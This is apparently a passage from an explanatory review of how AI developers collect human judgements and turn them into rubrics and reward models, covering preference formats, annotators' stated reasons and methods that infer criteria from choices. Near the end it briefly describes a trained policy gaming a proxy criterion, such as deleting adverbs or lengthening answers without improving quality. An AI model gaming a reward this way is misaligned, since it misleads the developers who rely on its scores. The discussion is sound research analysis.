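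Developers choose these numbers by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues instead have the reward model learn how large a lead corresponds to each answer. Their method matched or outperformed the others, and predicted the annotator's answer to within one level about 85 per cent of the time.

The value of these answers is less clear. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retest, people chose the same side again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9 per cent) where they had said "much better", compared with 58.6 per cent of cases where they had a slight preference. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

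*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested stated strength of preference on MultiPref, the dataset with four annotators per pair. Its method ranks an annotator's comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the stronger ones. Ranking the pairs by whether the annotator had called her preference clear or slight improved the reward model's result on a separate benchmark by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking them by how many of the four annotators agreed improved it by 3.0 points. Strength therefore seems useful, but four people's choices, which cost four times as much to collect, revealed it better than one person's description did.

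Confidence differs slightly from strength, since the editor may be certain that A is only a little better. A developer could use confidence in the same formulas, for example by treating "75 per cent sure" as a probability of 0.75. The result on stated strength is the closest evidence on whether this would help, and it isn't encouraging.

### Response time

Annotators reveal something about strength without being asked, because people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, build on a psychological model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold and the person decides. With suitable units, this gives

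difference in scores = average choice / average decision time

where a choice counts as 1 for A and −1 for B. Suppose A's lead doubles from 3 to 6 in these units. A would win more than 99.7 per cent of the time in either case, so a developer could hardly see the change from choices alone, but the average decision time would halve.

Developers seldom have repeated timings for the same pair, so Sawarni and colleagues estimate the average time from other data. They designed a loss that limits the effect of errors in that estimate. Training with this loss beat learning from choices alone on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including an image task.

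Real timings have been less useful so far. Kaufmann and colleagues compared times only within each annotator's work, to allow for slow and fast readers, and still found no benefit on MultiPref. They suggest that the annotators' other tasks, such as justifying their choices, may have hidden the pattern. Long texts also take longer to read, however clear the choice is. Quick judgements can also be careless. Bramley and Vitello excluded an examiner who averaged one second per judgement, and a reward model trained on response times would have treated those judgements as very strong preferences.

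### The formats side by side

The times and agreement figures below come from different materials, so only the first two rows are directly comparable. A dash means these studies give no figure.

| Format | Time per item | Agreement | Information gained | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, from Zhao and colleagues | 21–28 seconds per pair of paintings | Kendall's W 0.795 | Which is better | Adaptive pairing can inflate reliability, as Hamilton and Tawn found |
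| Score, from Zhao and colleagues | 12–46 seconds per painting | Kendall's W 0.697 | Order and level of quality | Experts use the scale differently |
| Edit, from *Can AI writing be salvaged?* | About 7 minutes per 200-word text | — | What to change, and a preferred version | — |
| Marked passage, from Shaib and colleagues | 10–15 minutes per news article, 4–7 per short answer | 64–80% overlap | Where the faults are | Annotators use the labels at different rates |
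| Tie, from Zhao and colleagues | — | — | That two items are close | Some experts call far more ties than others |
| Graded preference, from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | — | Same side on repeat: 73.9% if "much better", 58.6% if "slightly" | Rough strength of preference | — |
| Response time, from Kaufmann and colleagues | No extra time | — | No measurable gain on real data | Varies with annotators' speed and other tasks |

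## What happens when annotators are asked to explain their judgements?

A developer could also ask the editor for her reasons, which none of these formats requires. A sentence or two with each choice would give engineers something to inspect and perhaps a first draft of a rubric. However, the reasons may be false, and looking for them may change her choice.

### Explaining before judging

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. Before scoring the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The students who wrote about their subject agreed more closely with the experts' ratings (a correlation of 0.55) than those who analysed the jams (0.11).

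In the second experiment, 243 students read detailed information about nine psychology courses. The "experts" this time were students who had already taken them. Some participants wrote reasons for and against each course, and others rated how much each piece of information swayed them. Wilson and Schooler found that both groups were less likely than a comparison group to register for the courses the experts had rated highly. Rating every piece of information did more harm than writing reasons. This is a concern for developers who use rubrics, because an annotator who fills one in also considers one item after another.

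Wilson and Schooler suggested a different explanation for each kind of harm. People who look for reasons settle on features that are easy to describe, even if those features had little to do with their first reaction. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, give the example of someone who likes a Monet painting at first sight. Asked why, she may notice only that some of the colours are unpleasant and that haystacks are dull, and decide that she likes it less. An editor who liked a story for its rhythm might change her mind in the same way, because plot is easier to discuss. People who rate every feature find something good and something bad in each option, so the options start to look alike.

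Expert opinion is a debatable standard for taste, since a student who enjoys a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake. Wilson and colleagues accepted this, so they measured how satisfied people were later with their own choices. They let 43 women choose a free poster, either a Monet or Van Gogh print or something humorous, such as a captioned photograph of a cat. Of the 21 who had not analysed their reasons, 20 took an art print, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. When the researchers telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters. *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* (Thorsteinson and Withrow, 2009) describes a similar result on a task with a definite answer, a 1999 experiment by Halberstadt and Levine in which people who thought about their reasons predicted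 the winners of basketball games less accurately than people who went with their gut.

Newell and Shanks doubt that the jam study proves much about thinking in general. In *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an MIT Press Reader extract from their book *Open Minded*, they point out that most participants tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have been explaining tastes they no longer remembered clearly. Five people in an early version of the study wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five is too few to settle anything. The participants were also students, who lack the vocabulary that professional tasters develop.

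Later experiments give mixed evidence on how general the effect is. Thorsteinson and Withrow had 153 students rate four imaginary apartments under several conditions, and writing reasons for four minutes made no significant difference. *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000) found that giving reasons made people less accurate on an "intuitive" task and more accurate on an "analytic" one. *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) reports five experiments in which people who thought harder about their preferences became less consistent. That result needs some caution, because Dijksterhuis's related claim, that people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought, failed in a later experiment with almost 400 participants.

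Analysing reasons may change people's judgements less when they know the subject well. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of those who knew a lot. The knowledgeable group thought of reasons that fitted what they already believed. The editor knows a great deal about fiction, but this may not fully protect her judgement if she has no words for the part that decides her choice.

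Whether people explain their judgements before or after making them probably matters too. In the jam and poster studies, people wrote their reasons before giving their ratings. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reversed the order. Its 144 participants learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length, and saw the correct answer after each of 250 attempts. The formula behind the answers was hard to work out, so people did best by remembering similar bugs, much as chick sexers may do with rare types. One group had to explain 20 of their estimates well enough for somebody else to reproduce them, but found out that an estimate needed explaining only after they had made it.

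When the participants later judged new bugs, those who had explained their judgements had a typical error of 6.2 on a 50-point scale, against 5.5 for those who had never explained anything. A statistical test favoured no difference between the conditions by more than five to one. A second experiment, with 110 people and a simpler formula, also found no effect on accuracy. Explaining did lower people's confidence in the estimates they had to explain. These participants had constant feedback to correct them, which annotators seldom get, but the result still suggests that a developer should record the editor's choice before asking the editor to explain it.

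### Defending a choice nobody made

Recording the choice first keeps the explanation from changing it, but doesn't make the explanation true. In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but on three of the 15 pairs he used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected.

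Participants noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they usually explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. The researchers call this choice blindness. They found these explanations about as specific, emotional and certain as explanations of real choices. In 2010 Hall, Johansson and colleagues repeated the trick in a supermarket with jam and tea, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

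These results show that a detailed, confident explanation can be false, so a developer cannot pick out the true ones by reading them. It is better to test whether a stated reason predicts the annotator's next choices. The results don't show that people always invent their reasons. Many of the faces were probably about equally attractive to the person choosing, and an editor handed a story she disliked would surely notice more often.

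### Asking about one case

Interviewers have developed ways to get more useful answers than "the ending has to feel earned". One is the critical decision method, which Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described in 1989 after interviewing fire commanders. An interview with the editor using this method would go roughly as follows.

1. The interviewer asks her to choose one real decision in which her experience made a difference, such as a story that her colleagues wanted to reject and she accepted.
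2. She tells what happened from beginning to end without interruption.
3. The interviewer tells it back to her, and she corrects mistakes and fills gaps.
4. Together they put the events on a timeline and mark the points at which she changed her mind or could have decided differently.
5. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what she had noticed, what it reminded her of and what else she had considered doing.
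6. The interviewer changes the facts. Would she still have accepted the story if its last page had been missing, and what would a new editor have overlooked?

Most of these questions concern what she noticed and did, so she doesn't have to produce a theory of her own taste. When people are asked for such a theory, they tend to fall back on plausible general beliefs. The best support for the method comes from work with neonatal nurses, whose list of warning signs was confirmed at a second hospital. That confirmation matters because the interview relies on memory, and a memorable decision may be unlike ordinary ones. If an annotator compares hundreds of outputs a week, the interviewer could use a close pair from that morning and keep both texts in view.

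The repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly introduced in 1955, relies on contrasts between examples. The interviewer takes three stories and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. Suppose the editor says that two of them stop before the reader expects, while the third ties everything up. The interviewer writes these down as the two ends of a scale, and she places every story on it from 1 to 5. They then take another three stories and continue until she has no new distinctions to offer. An invented grid for five stories might look like this:

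| Scale, from 1 to 5 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops early – ties everything up | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Leaves feelings unspoken – names them | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| One narrator – many voices | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Her ranking, best first | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The first two scales never differ by more than a point, so they may be two names for one quality. Their correlations with her ranking are 0.96 and 0.77. The number of voices has zero correlation with her ranking, although she evidently notices it. A real grid would need more stories, and a scale that correlates with her ranking may still measure something that only occurs alongside whatever she is responding to.

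In the mid-1980s, during the expert-systems boom, John Boose at Boeing gave Kelly's method a commercial trial. He wrote a program that conducted the interview and turned the grid into a working prototype within hours. That speed doesn't show that the prototypes were correct. Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues later compared ordinary interviews with related techniques in which experts sorted or arranged examples. The sorting tasks drew out about as much usable knowledge as the interviews, and both did better than having experts think aloud while they worked.

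Neither method can recover a quality that the expert has no words for. An interviewer can still ask her to point to it, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with the chick sexer, or have a model propose criteria based on her choices.

### Experts who write rubrics

AI developers usually skip the interview and ask experts to write the criteria themselves. A well-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 to test how well models answer questions about health. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for them, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and GPT-4.1 judges whether a reply meets it.

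The physicians had an easier job than the editor would have writing a general rubric for fiction, because they only had to say what a good reply to a particular patient would contain, not define good medical advice in general. But a criterion written for one conversation may be useless for the next.

OpenAI tested agreement on 34 criteria that recur across conversations and that several physicians had endorsed. On five of the seven themes in the test, GPT-4.1's verdicts matched the physicians' better than the average physician's did. The physicians themselves often disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) attributes 15.8 per cent of the variation in their verdicts to the criterion, only 2.4 per cent to the physician, and the remaining 81.8 per cent to the individual case. So the disagreement did not come mainly from some physicians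 being stricter than others, or from a few badly worded criteria. Agreement on verdicts also does not show whether another physician would have written the same criteria.

Experts can find the writing itself confusing. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The developers drafted criteria from published advice but found them too generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two pedagogy specialists. The specialists edited the draft, compared some of the chatbot's answers with an LLM judge's scores, and then tried the chatbot.

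Several participants lost track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria. One said it had taken a while to work out what the group was meant to assess. Another needed more time to connect the criteria with their own work experience and would have liked to see them in advance. Participants understood the LLM judge's role only when they saw its scores and explanations for real answers. When they disagreed with a score, they tried to correct it by clarifying the wording and the numerical scales.

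The changes stayed small, which Szymanski and colleagues attribute to the fact that nobody could rerun the judge during the session to see what an edit did. One specialist asked to be able to do this. The team later invited specialists to score whole conversations against the finished criteria, but the work was so tedious that the developers took it over, trusting that they had learned how the specialists would score. The sample was small, with six specialists at one university, but their difficulties came more from having to predict how a model would apply a sentence than from ignorance of teaching.

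### Criteria that change during grading

The pedagogy specialists started with criteria and saw outputs afterwards. Shreya Shankar and colleagues found a problem with this order in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They built a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs, and watched nine practitioners use it. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading, a problem the researchers call criteria drift.

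Some of the drift came from practitioners adding criteria when they saw kinds of mistakes they had not imagined. They also reinterpreted existing criteria, sometimes to fit what the model tended to produce. The additions are a reason to judge outputs before writing criteria, because nobody can list faults they have yet to see. But a reinterpretation could mean that the practitioner had come to understand her own standard better, or that she had got used to poor work and lowered it.

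A developer can check which of these has happened by mixing some early outputs back in without telling the annotator, and having other experts judge any she grades differently the second time. Her early grades may need redoing either way, since she gave them under a different standard.

The experiments on reasons and the findings on criteria drift suggest a practical order of work. The editor would first choose between a few dozen varied pairs without explaining her choices. An interviewer would then discuss the close or surprising choices with her and draft criteria from what she noticed. Finally, somebody else would apply the draft to pairs she had judged but not discussed. If that person's choices differ from hers, either the draft is missing something or other people interpret its wording differently. No published study has compared this whole sequence with asking for a rubric at the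 start, so the case for it rests on evidence for its separate parts.

### Reasons as training data

Developers can also skip the rubric and train a reward model directly on the reasons. In an encouraging precedent from 2007, Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko had annotators highlight the passages in film reviews that justified calling each review positive or negative. A program trained on both the highlights and the labels classified new reviews more accurately than one trained on the labels alone. Highlighting took annotators longer, but they didn't have to put their reasons into words.

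Written reasons have produced less consistent results. When NVIDIA added preferences to its HelpSteer2 dataset in 2024, annotators wrote a short justification for each choice. The company trained one type of reward model to write such a justification before giving its verdict, but this model scored lower on a standard benchmark than models trained only on choices or ratings.

*Outcome Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) got a better result from annotators' explanations by breaking each one into separate points. It rewarded a judge model both for choosing the same output as the annotators and for relying on the same points. This beat rewarding the choice alone by about 5 per cent on average across two benchmarks. Policies trained with the judge also improved, including by about 7 per cent on creative writing. The result may differ from NVIDIA's because much of what a model learns from imitating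 justifications is phrasing, whereas this judge was rewarded for the content of its reasons.

The gain could have occurred even if the annotators hadn't reported their real reasons. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people offer causes that are generally plausible, and a model could benefit from learning what people generally consider a good reason. It would then get better at the part of the task that people can explain, without learning any more of what the editor cannot put into words. To test this, a developer could compare models trained on an annotator's own reasons with models trained on reasons someone else wrote for the same choices.

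### One code, many inspectors

Even a written standard with legal force leaves room for judgement. Food inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding King County all apply the same health code. For *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), Daniel Ho, a legal scholar who co-wrote the preference study with Spangher and others, randomly assigned half of them to more than four months of peer review. Pairs of inspectors visited a restaurant together, recorded violations separately, and then discussed where they differed. They disagreed 60 per cent of the time.

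The disagreements showed which items in the code caused trouble. Inspectors discussed these in weekly meetings, and the department used the discussions to write guidance and plan training. Ho then compared the two halves of the staff across more than 28,000 inspections they carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to record 17 to 19 per cent more violations, and their results appeared to vary less from one inspector to another.

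Nobody knew the correct judgements for the kitchens, so the increase could mean that inspectors had become stricter without becoming more accurate. It seems more likely that they had been missing violations, because each pair had to settle disagreements about things both inspectors could go back and check. Some of what they learned went into the new guidance, which a newcomer or an LLM judge could read. The rest may have stayed with the inspectors who had argued over the cases, and the trial was not designed to separate the two.

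## Can the criteria be worked out from the judgements?

An interview takes the editor's time and requires her to put into words what she noticed. A developer who already has a few hundred of her choices can instead give them to a language model and ask what separates the stories she picked from the ones she turned down. These methods differ in detail but follow roughly the same procedure.

1. Divide her recorded pairs into a training part and a test part.
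2. Show the model one training pair at a time, with her choice marked, and ask for criteria that would separate the winner from the loser.
3. Have an LLM judge apply each proposed criterion by itself to all the training pairs, without seeing her choices. For each pair, the judge names the story that the criterion favours or answers that the criterion doesn't apply.
4. Keep the criteria that usually favour the story she chose, and drop those that seldom apply.
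5. Merge criteria that mean the same thing.
6. Set weights so that the criteria together reproduce as many of her choices as possible.
7. Apply the finished rubric to the test pairs and count how often it picks her story.

Suppose the editor compares two stories about the sale of a family house. In story A, the daughter hands over the keys and sees that the buyer has already measured the windows for curtains. Story B ends with the daughter reflecting that people, not walls, make a home. The editor picks A. Given both stories, the model generates four criteria, which might perform as follows on 100 training pairs (the stories and numbers are invented).

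| Prefer the story that … | Applies to | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ends on an image or action, not a lesson | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| leaves the meaning of its ending unexplained | 58 | 43 | 15 |
| is shorter | 96 | 52 | 44 |
| has a buyer in it | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The developer drops the criterion about the buyer, which has little to do with any other pair, and merges the two about endings. She can weight the remaining two with Bradley and Terry's formula, where a story's score is the total weight of the criteria that favour it. Weights of about 1.1 for the ending and 0.2 for length would fit these counts. If story C has the better ending but story D is shorter, their scores differ by 0.9, and the rubric gives C a 71 per cent chance of being preferred.

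The test pairs matter because a model can propose many criteria, and some will fit the training pairs by luck. If 100 useless criteria each applied to 60 pairs, the most accurate would probably be right on about 40.

### From choices to principles

In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model judges outputs by a written list of principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reversed this in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, looking for the short list of principles that would best let a model reproduce choices people had already made. The procedure above comes from their algorithm, which merges similar principles before testing them, to save computation, and ranks them by right answers minus wrong ones instead of fitting weights.

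Findeis and colleagues inferred principles from 65 pairs of chatbot answers and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o did about as well without the principles as with them, because it already shared most of the annotators' tastes. Inferred rubrics are generally hard to test for this reason, since a judge with ordinary tastes can predict ordinary choices whatever the rubric contains. So the researchers also reversed every choice, making the rejected answer the winner. GPT-4o then matched 27 per cent of the test choices without principles and 66 per cent with principles inferred from the reversed training pairs.

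The list had therefore given the model information it would not have supplied on its own, but less than it already had about the real choices, because matching 27 per cent of the reversed choices means matching about 73 per cent of the originals. Anthropic's Claude models could also use principles that GPT-4o had written, with some loss, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with them. When the researchers did not check the principles against the choices, the judges did no better than chance on reversed choices.

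Findeis and colleagues also wrote personal lists of principles for two users of a public comparison website, who had made 9 and 12 choices. Each list helped to predict its own user's choices but did not work well for the other's. There were too few choices to set some aside for testing, so this shows only that three principles can be made to fit about ten decisions.

### Looking harder at the contrast

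A model that proposes criteria in one step tends to produce generic ones. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that most rubrics in an existing dataset had at least seven criteria, and that deleting a few at random before training changed a reward model's accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points. In their own method, the model first picks the aspects of quality that matter for the prompt and assesses each output in the pair on them. It must quote the words in the prompt and the output that support each assessment. It then writes a short rubric to account for the difference between the outputs. The researchers keep a rubric if a judge using it arrives at the recorded choice, and train a smaller model to write similar ones.

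The same small judge averaged 76.4 per cent accuracy on three benchmarks without a rubric, 79.0 with rubrics written in one step and 85.8 with the contrast-driven rubrics. Increasing the number of training examples from one thousand to twelve thousand raised the average only from 85.6 to 86.0.

However, these rubrics differ from a statement of the editor's taste, because the smaller model writes a new one for every pair after reading both outputs. In one example, the better answer was a concise executive summary, and the worse one was longer and broke off mid-sentence. The model wrote that a summary must be complete and must not contain unrequested headings. Both rules describe faults of the longer answer, so the model may have largely decided the case before the judge applied them. That doesn't matter to a developer who only wants accurate verdicts, but someone who wants to know what the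 annotators value would still have to find out what thousands of these rubrics have in common.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for extending a rubric during training, because experts who write criteria in advance cannot foresee every fault that a policy will develop. At each step, the method pairs outputs from the current policy with outputs from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the existing rubric misses, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates. Eight pairs yield about eight new criteria for a prompt, and the method adds these to the human-written ones before the policy's next update.

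The method raised a small model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares its answers with another model's, from 46.4 per cent with human-written rubrics alone to 55.0 per cent. Some of that gain probably came from longer answers, because the win rate corrected for length rose only from 28.0 to 30.4 per cent. Comparing two outputs worked better than drawing criteria from one output at a time, which gave a win rate of 48.1 per cent before the length correction.

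Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in a training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. The proof assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, which is in doubt when a judge's knowledge is tacit. Also, no annotator chooses between the paired outputs. The language model selects which differences to turn into criteria, so the new criteria may not match the editor's standards.

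### Learning from comments

Editors and teachers leave another kind of record in their margin comments. A comment such as "we don't need to be told this" shows where the reviewer saw a problem and roughly what it was, though it doesn't give a general rule. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover a reviewer's criteria from a collection of such comments.

A language model first reads the training comments and drafts a rubric. Each criterion states when to comment, what concern to raise and in how much detail, how the criterion differs from similar ones, and which past comments illustrate it. The model then receives a document, a marked passage and the rubric, predicts the reviewer's comment, and names the criteria it used. An LLM judge scores the prediction from 0 to 10 on how closely it matches the real comment's concern and level of detail.

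Another model then revises the rubric. It receives each prediction with the real comment, the judge's reasoning and the criteria behind the prediction, so it can identify which criterion went wrong and where. It may split a broad criterion, clarify when one applies, add a missing one or remove a duplicate. Yoshida and colleagues repeated this for ten rounds, picked the version that did best on a separate set of documents, and tested it on documents they had not used for revision or selection.

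Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 after repair. Most of the improvement came from having a rubric at all. Giving the model the three most similar past comments instead of a rubric produced an average of 3.97. For research proposals, where all the comments came from one reviewer, the repaired rubric grew from five criteria to nine. One new criterion covered literature reviews that list papers without comparing them, and another described what the reviewer liked to praise.

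The gains behind this average varied widely between tasks. Only two of the nine tasks used comments by real people, on research proposals and on essays. Scores there rose from 3.00 to 3.42 and from 7.98 to 8.71, a mean gain of about 0.6 points. In the other seven, a language model wrote the comments from an existing rubric, and the mean gain was about 2.4 points. Those seven tasks therefore had a complete written standard to find, and we can't assume the editor has one. The smaller gains are the better guide to what the method would do for her.

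In the test, the model was also told which passages to comment on. This makes scoring easier, but noticing that a passage needs attention may be much of the skill, as it seemed to be for the copy-editors who marked "slop". A rubric that helps a model guess the comment on a marked sentence might not help it much in finding the sentence. Comments also include only what the reviewer managed to put into words about a passage, so they leave out anything she felt but didn't comment on.

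### Rules that a person can read

Criteria written in English have another weakness, which is that their meaning depends on how the judge interprets them. The readable reward trees that Bewley and colleagues built for simulated aircraft avoid this by using rules such as "altitude below 50", which leave no room for interpretation. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) wanted to capture the judgement of fast-jet pilots, who recognise good handling but cannot always say why. They deliberately treated this knowledge as entirely tacit, though they accepted that real pilots could state some of it.

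The method scores each simulated flight to fit the pairwise choices, then searches for rules that separate moments in good flights from moments in bad ones. It adds whichever rule most reduces the number of wrongly predicted choices, then removes rules that contribute little.

No pilot made any of the choices. Collecting enough of them would have been expensive, so the researchers wrote formulas to stand in for pilots. The formula for following another jet was

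score = −(distance + 0.05 × closing speed + 10 × error in alignment)

and the tree could choose among 30 measurements that included all of these. As with the synthetic comments, the criteria were articulable from the start. The experiment could show that the method finds a rule when one exists, and to a fair extent it did. For a task that involved chasing a jet without flying too low, the best tree learned the altitude limit well enough that the trained policy broke it in only 8 of 500 flights. Both trees and neural networks also coped with choices that were wrong up to about 20 per cent of the time.

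On two of the three tasks, the trees predicted the choices more accurately than neural networks did, but the policies trained on them were somewhat worse. In the following task, the typical tree-trained policy fell 12 per cent of the way from the best available performance towards random flying, while the typical policy trained on a neural network showed no loss. A rubric's accuracy on recorded pairs may be a poor guide to how well a policy trained on it will perform.

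### Models' criteria and people's criteria

All these methods rely on a model to think of the right criteria. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this without any choices to learn from. They collected 1,147 pairs of outputs, chosen to be difficult, often because the worse output was longer or looked more professional. People wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the outputs. Seven LLM judges then chose between the outputs using either their own rubrics or the human ones.

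Every judge was 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with the human rubrics than with its own. GPT-5.1, for example, went from 54.6 to 82.9 per cent. One prompt asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate, while a model's rubric rewarded one that assumed 3 per cent and did the sum.

More computation did not close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 of its own rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent, and rounds of revision made little difference. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4 to 85.3 per cent when it used eight human-written criteria instead of two. The best of five methods for generating rubrics recovered only 53.8 per cent of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria generated by each method matched no human criterion.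 The gap was about as wide for GPT-5.1 as for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so it may persist in newer models.

An inferred rubric has an advantage over these, because the editor's choices can expose a bad criterion. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) show why such a check is needed. They had two small judge models write their own rubrics. Across four benchmarks, the rubrics lowered one judge's average accuracy from 55.0 to 52.8 per cent and raised the other's from 74.7 to 75.6. Individual rubrics could help or hurt much more than these averages suggest. On 300 difficult pairs, the stronger judge scored 61.0 per cent with no rubric, 74.7 with rubrics that GPT-5 had rated highly and 49.3 with ones it had rated poorly. GPT-5 was shown which output had won when it rated the rubrics, so part of that spread comes from selecting rubrics that pointed to the right answer.

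Their remedy uses only recorded choices. For each pair, a model writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers keep the one that pushes the judge furthest towards the recorded winner and the one that pushes it furthest away. They train that model to write helpful rubrics, and the judge to recognise and ignore misleading ones. Average accuracy rose to 58.3 and 78.5 per cent. The stronger judge then did as well as it had with rubrics from a model four times its size. Training the judge to ignore misleading rubrics contributed more than training the model to write better ones.

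### Criteria without weights

Even sound criteria can fail to determine which answer is better if they have no weights. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about getting to a campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in no more than twelve words. Each meets two of the four criteria. If naming two options and mentioning the cost weigh 0.35 each and the other two criteria weigh 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result.

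LLM judges often pick a winner even when the rubric doesn't settle which answer is better. Pan and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol 200 pairs of short answers with conflicting strengths, each in both orders, and let it say that the rubric did not decide between them. It still named a winner 44 per cent of the time, usually without mentioning how it had weighed one criterion against another. When it named a winner and one answer was ahead on more criteria, it always chose that answer. A judge that counts criteria would rank work very differently from an editor who would forgive almost anything for the right ending.

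The developer can infer the missing weights from her choices. Suppose two stories are equally original, and she prefers the one with the better ending to the one with the better dialogue. She must then give endings more weight than dialogue. If another choice shows that she gives dialogue more weight than originality, she must also give endings more weight than originality. The developer can then predict, without asking her, that she will prefer a better ending to more originality when the dialogue is equally good. But a story with a better ending could still lose to one with both better dialogue and more originality, so the developer needs her judgement on a pair like that.

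Pan and colleagues tried to work out how 80 annotators from MultiPref weighted helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The annotators had scored outputs on each criterion and given an overall preference. The researchers used up to four of each person's early comparisons in which the criteria conflicted. For 78 of the 80 people, some set of weights fitted all the answers, although 14 of those 78 had provided no information about their weights. In the later data, people had an overall preference on 3,515 pairs. In 3,269 of these, one output was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, and people almost always preferred it. The recovered weights predicted a preference for 106 of the other 246 pairs, and 90 of those predictions were correct.

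That is useful for so few questions, but the 15 per cent error rate is much higher than the 0.7 per cent on the pairs that needed no weights. Allowing eight comparisons instead of four led to slightly fewer extra decisions, partly because a single contradictory answer can rule out every possible set of weights. A method that tolerates occasional mistakes, such as fitting Bradley and Terry's formula, should work better for people who sometimes change their minds.

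Differences in how people weight the criteria may be a smaller problem than differences in how they apply them. When Pan and colleagues replaced each person's scores on the three criteria with the average of other people's scores for the same outputs, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 0.6 to 28.8 per cent. People evidently apply the same criteria very differently, or some of them may have chosen a favourite first and scored the criteria to match, which would make their own scores look like better explanations than they are.

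### Predicting choices and explaining them

Suppose that a developer recovers a rubric from the editor's choices, and it picks the story she chose in 80 per cent of unseen pairs. This result supports the claim that, in stories like the ones tested, the rubric's criteria tend to accompany whatever she looks for, but not that they are what she looks for. Findeis and colleagues warn that several lists may fit the same choices equally well, and that none can be claimed as the annotator's true reasoning. Liu and colleagues call the differences that their method finds causal, but their experiments measure how well the rubrics predict choices, which cannot establish causation.

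In two large sets of preferences between chatbot answers, Findeis and colleagues found that the principle "choose the overly long answer" matched the annotators' choices about 57 per cent of the time. Presumably no annotator set out to reward excessive length. The choices alone do not show whether longer answers contained more of what people wanted or length swayed them without their noticing, as position may have swayed the shoppers choosing stockings. If length did sway them, the inferred principle would explain their choices more accurately than they could have themselves.

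The distinction makes little difference if the developer only wants to sort more stories from the same source, but it matters a great deal in training, because a policy can learn to satisfy a criterion without producing the quality that used to accompany it. If the editor responds to rhythm, and stories with good rhythm happen to contain few adverbs, a rubric that penalises adverbs will predict her choices well until a policy starts deleting adverbs from clumsy sentences without improving their rhythm.

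A developer can narrow down the possible rubrics by finding pairs for which two equally successful ones give different answers, and asking the editor to judge those pairs. Comparing mistakes also helps. Biederman and Shiffrar's best evidence that they had found the chick sexers' rule was that novices who used it failed on the same pictures as the professionals. Likewise, if a rubric captured the editor's criteria, it should give nearly equal scores to the two items in any pair on which she hesitates or changes her mind.

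The most direct way to test a criterion is to change only the feature it describes. Someone could take stories that the editor chose, replace each closing image with a stated lesson, leave the rest alone and see whether she still prefers them to their rivals. If she does so as often as before, the criterion about endings was probably a proxy for something else. Endings suit this test because they can be replaced separately. Rhythm would be much harder to isolate, since altering it also means changing the words.

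## What happens when a model is trained only on the written criteria?

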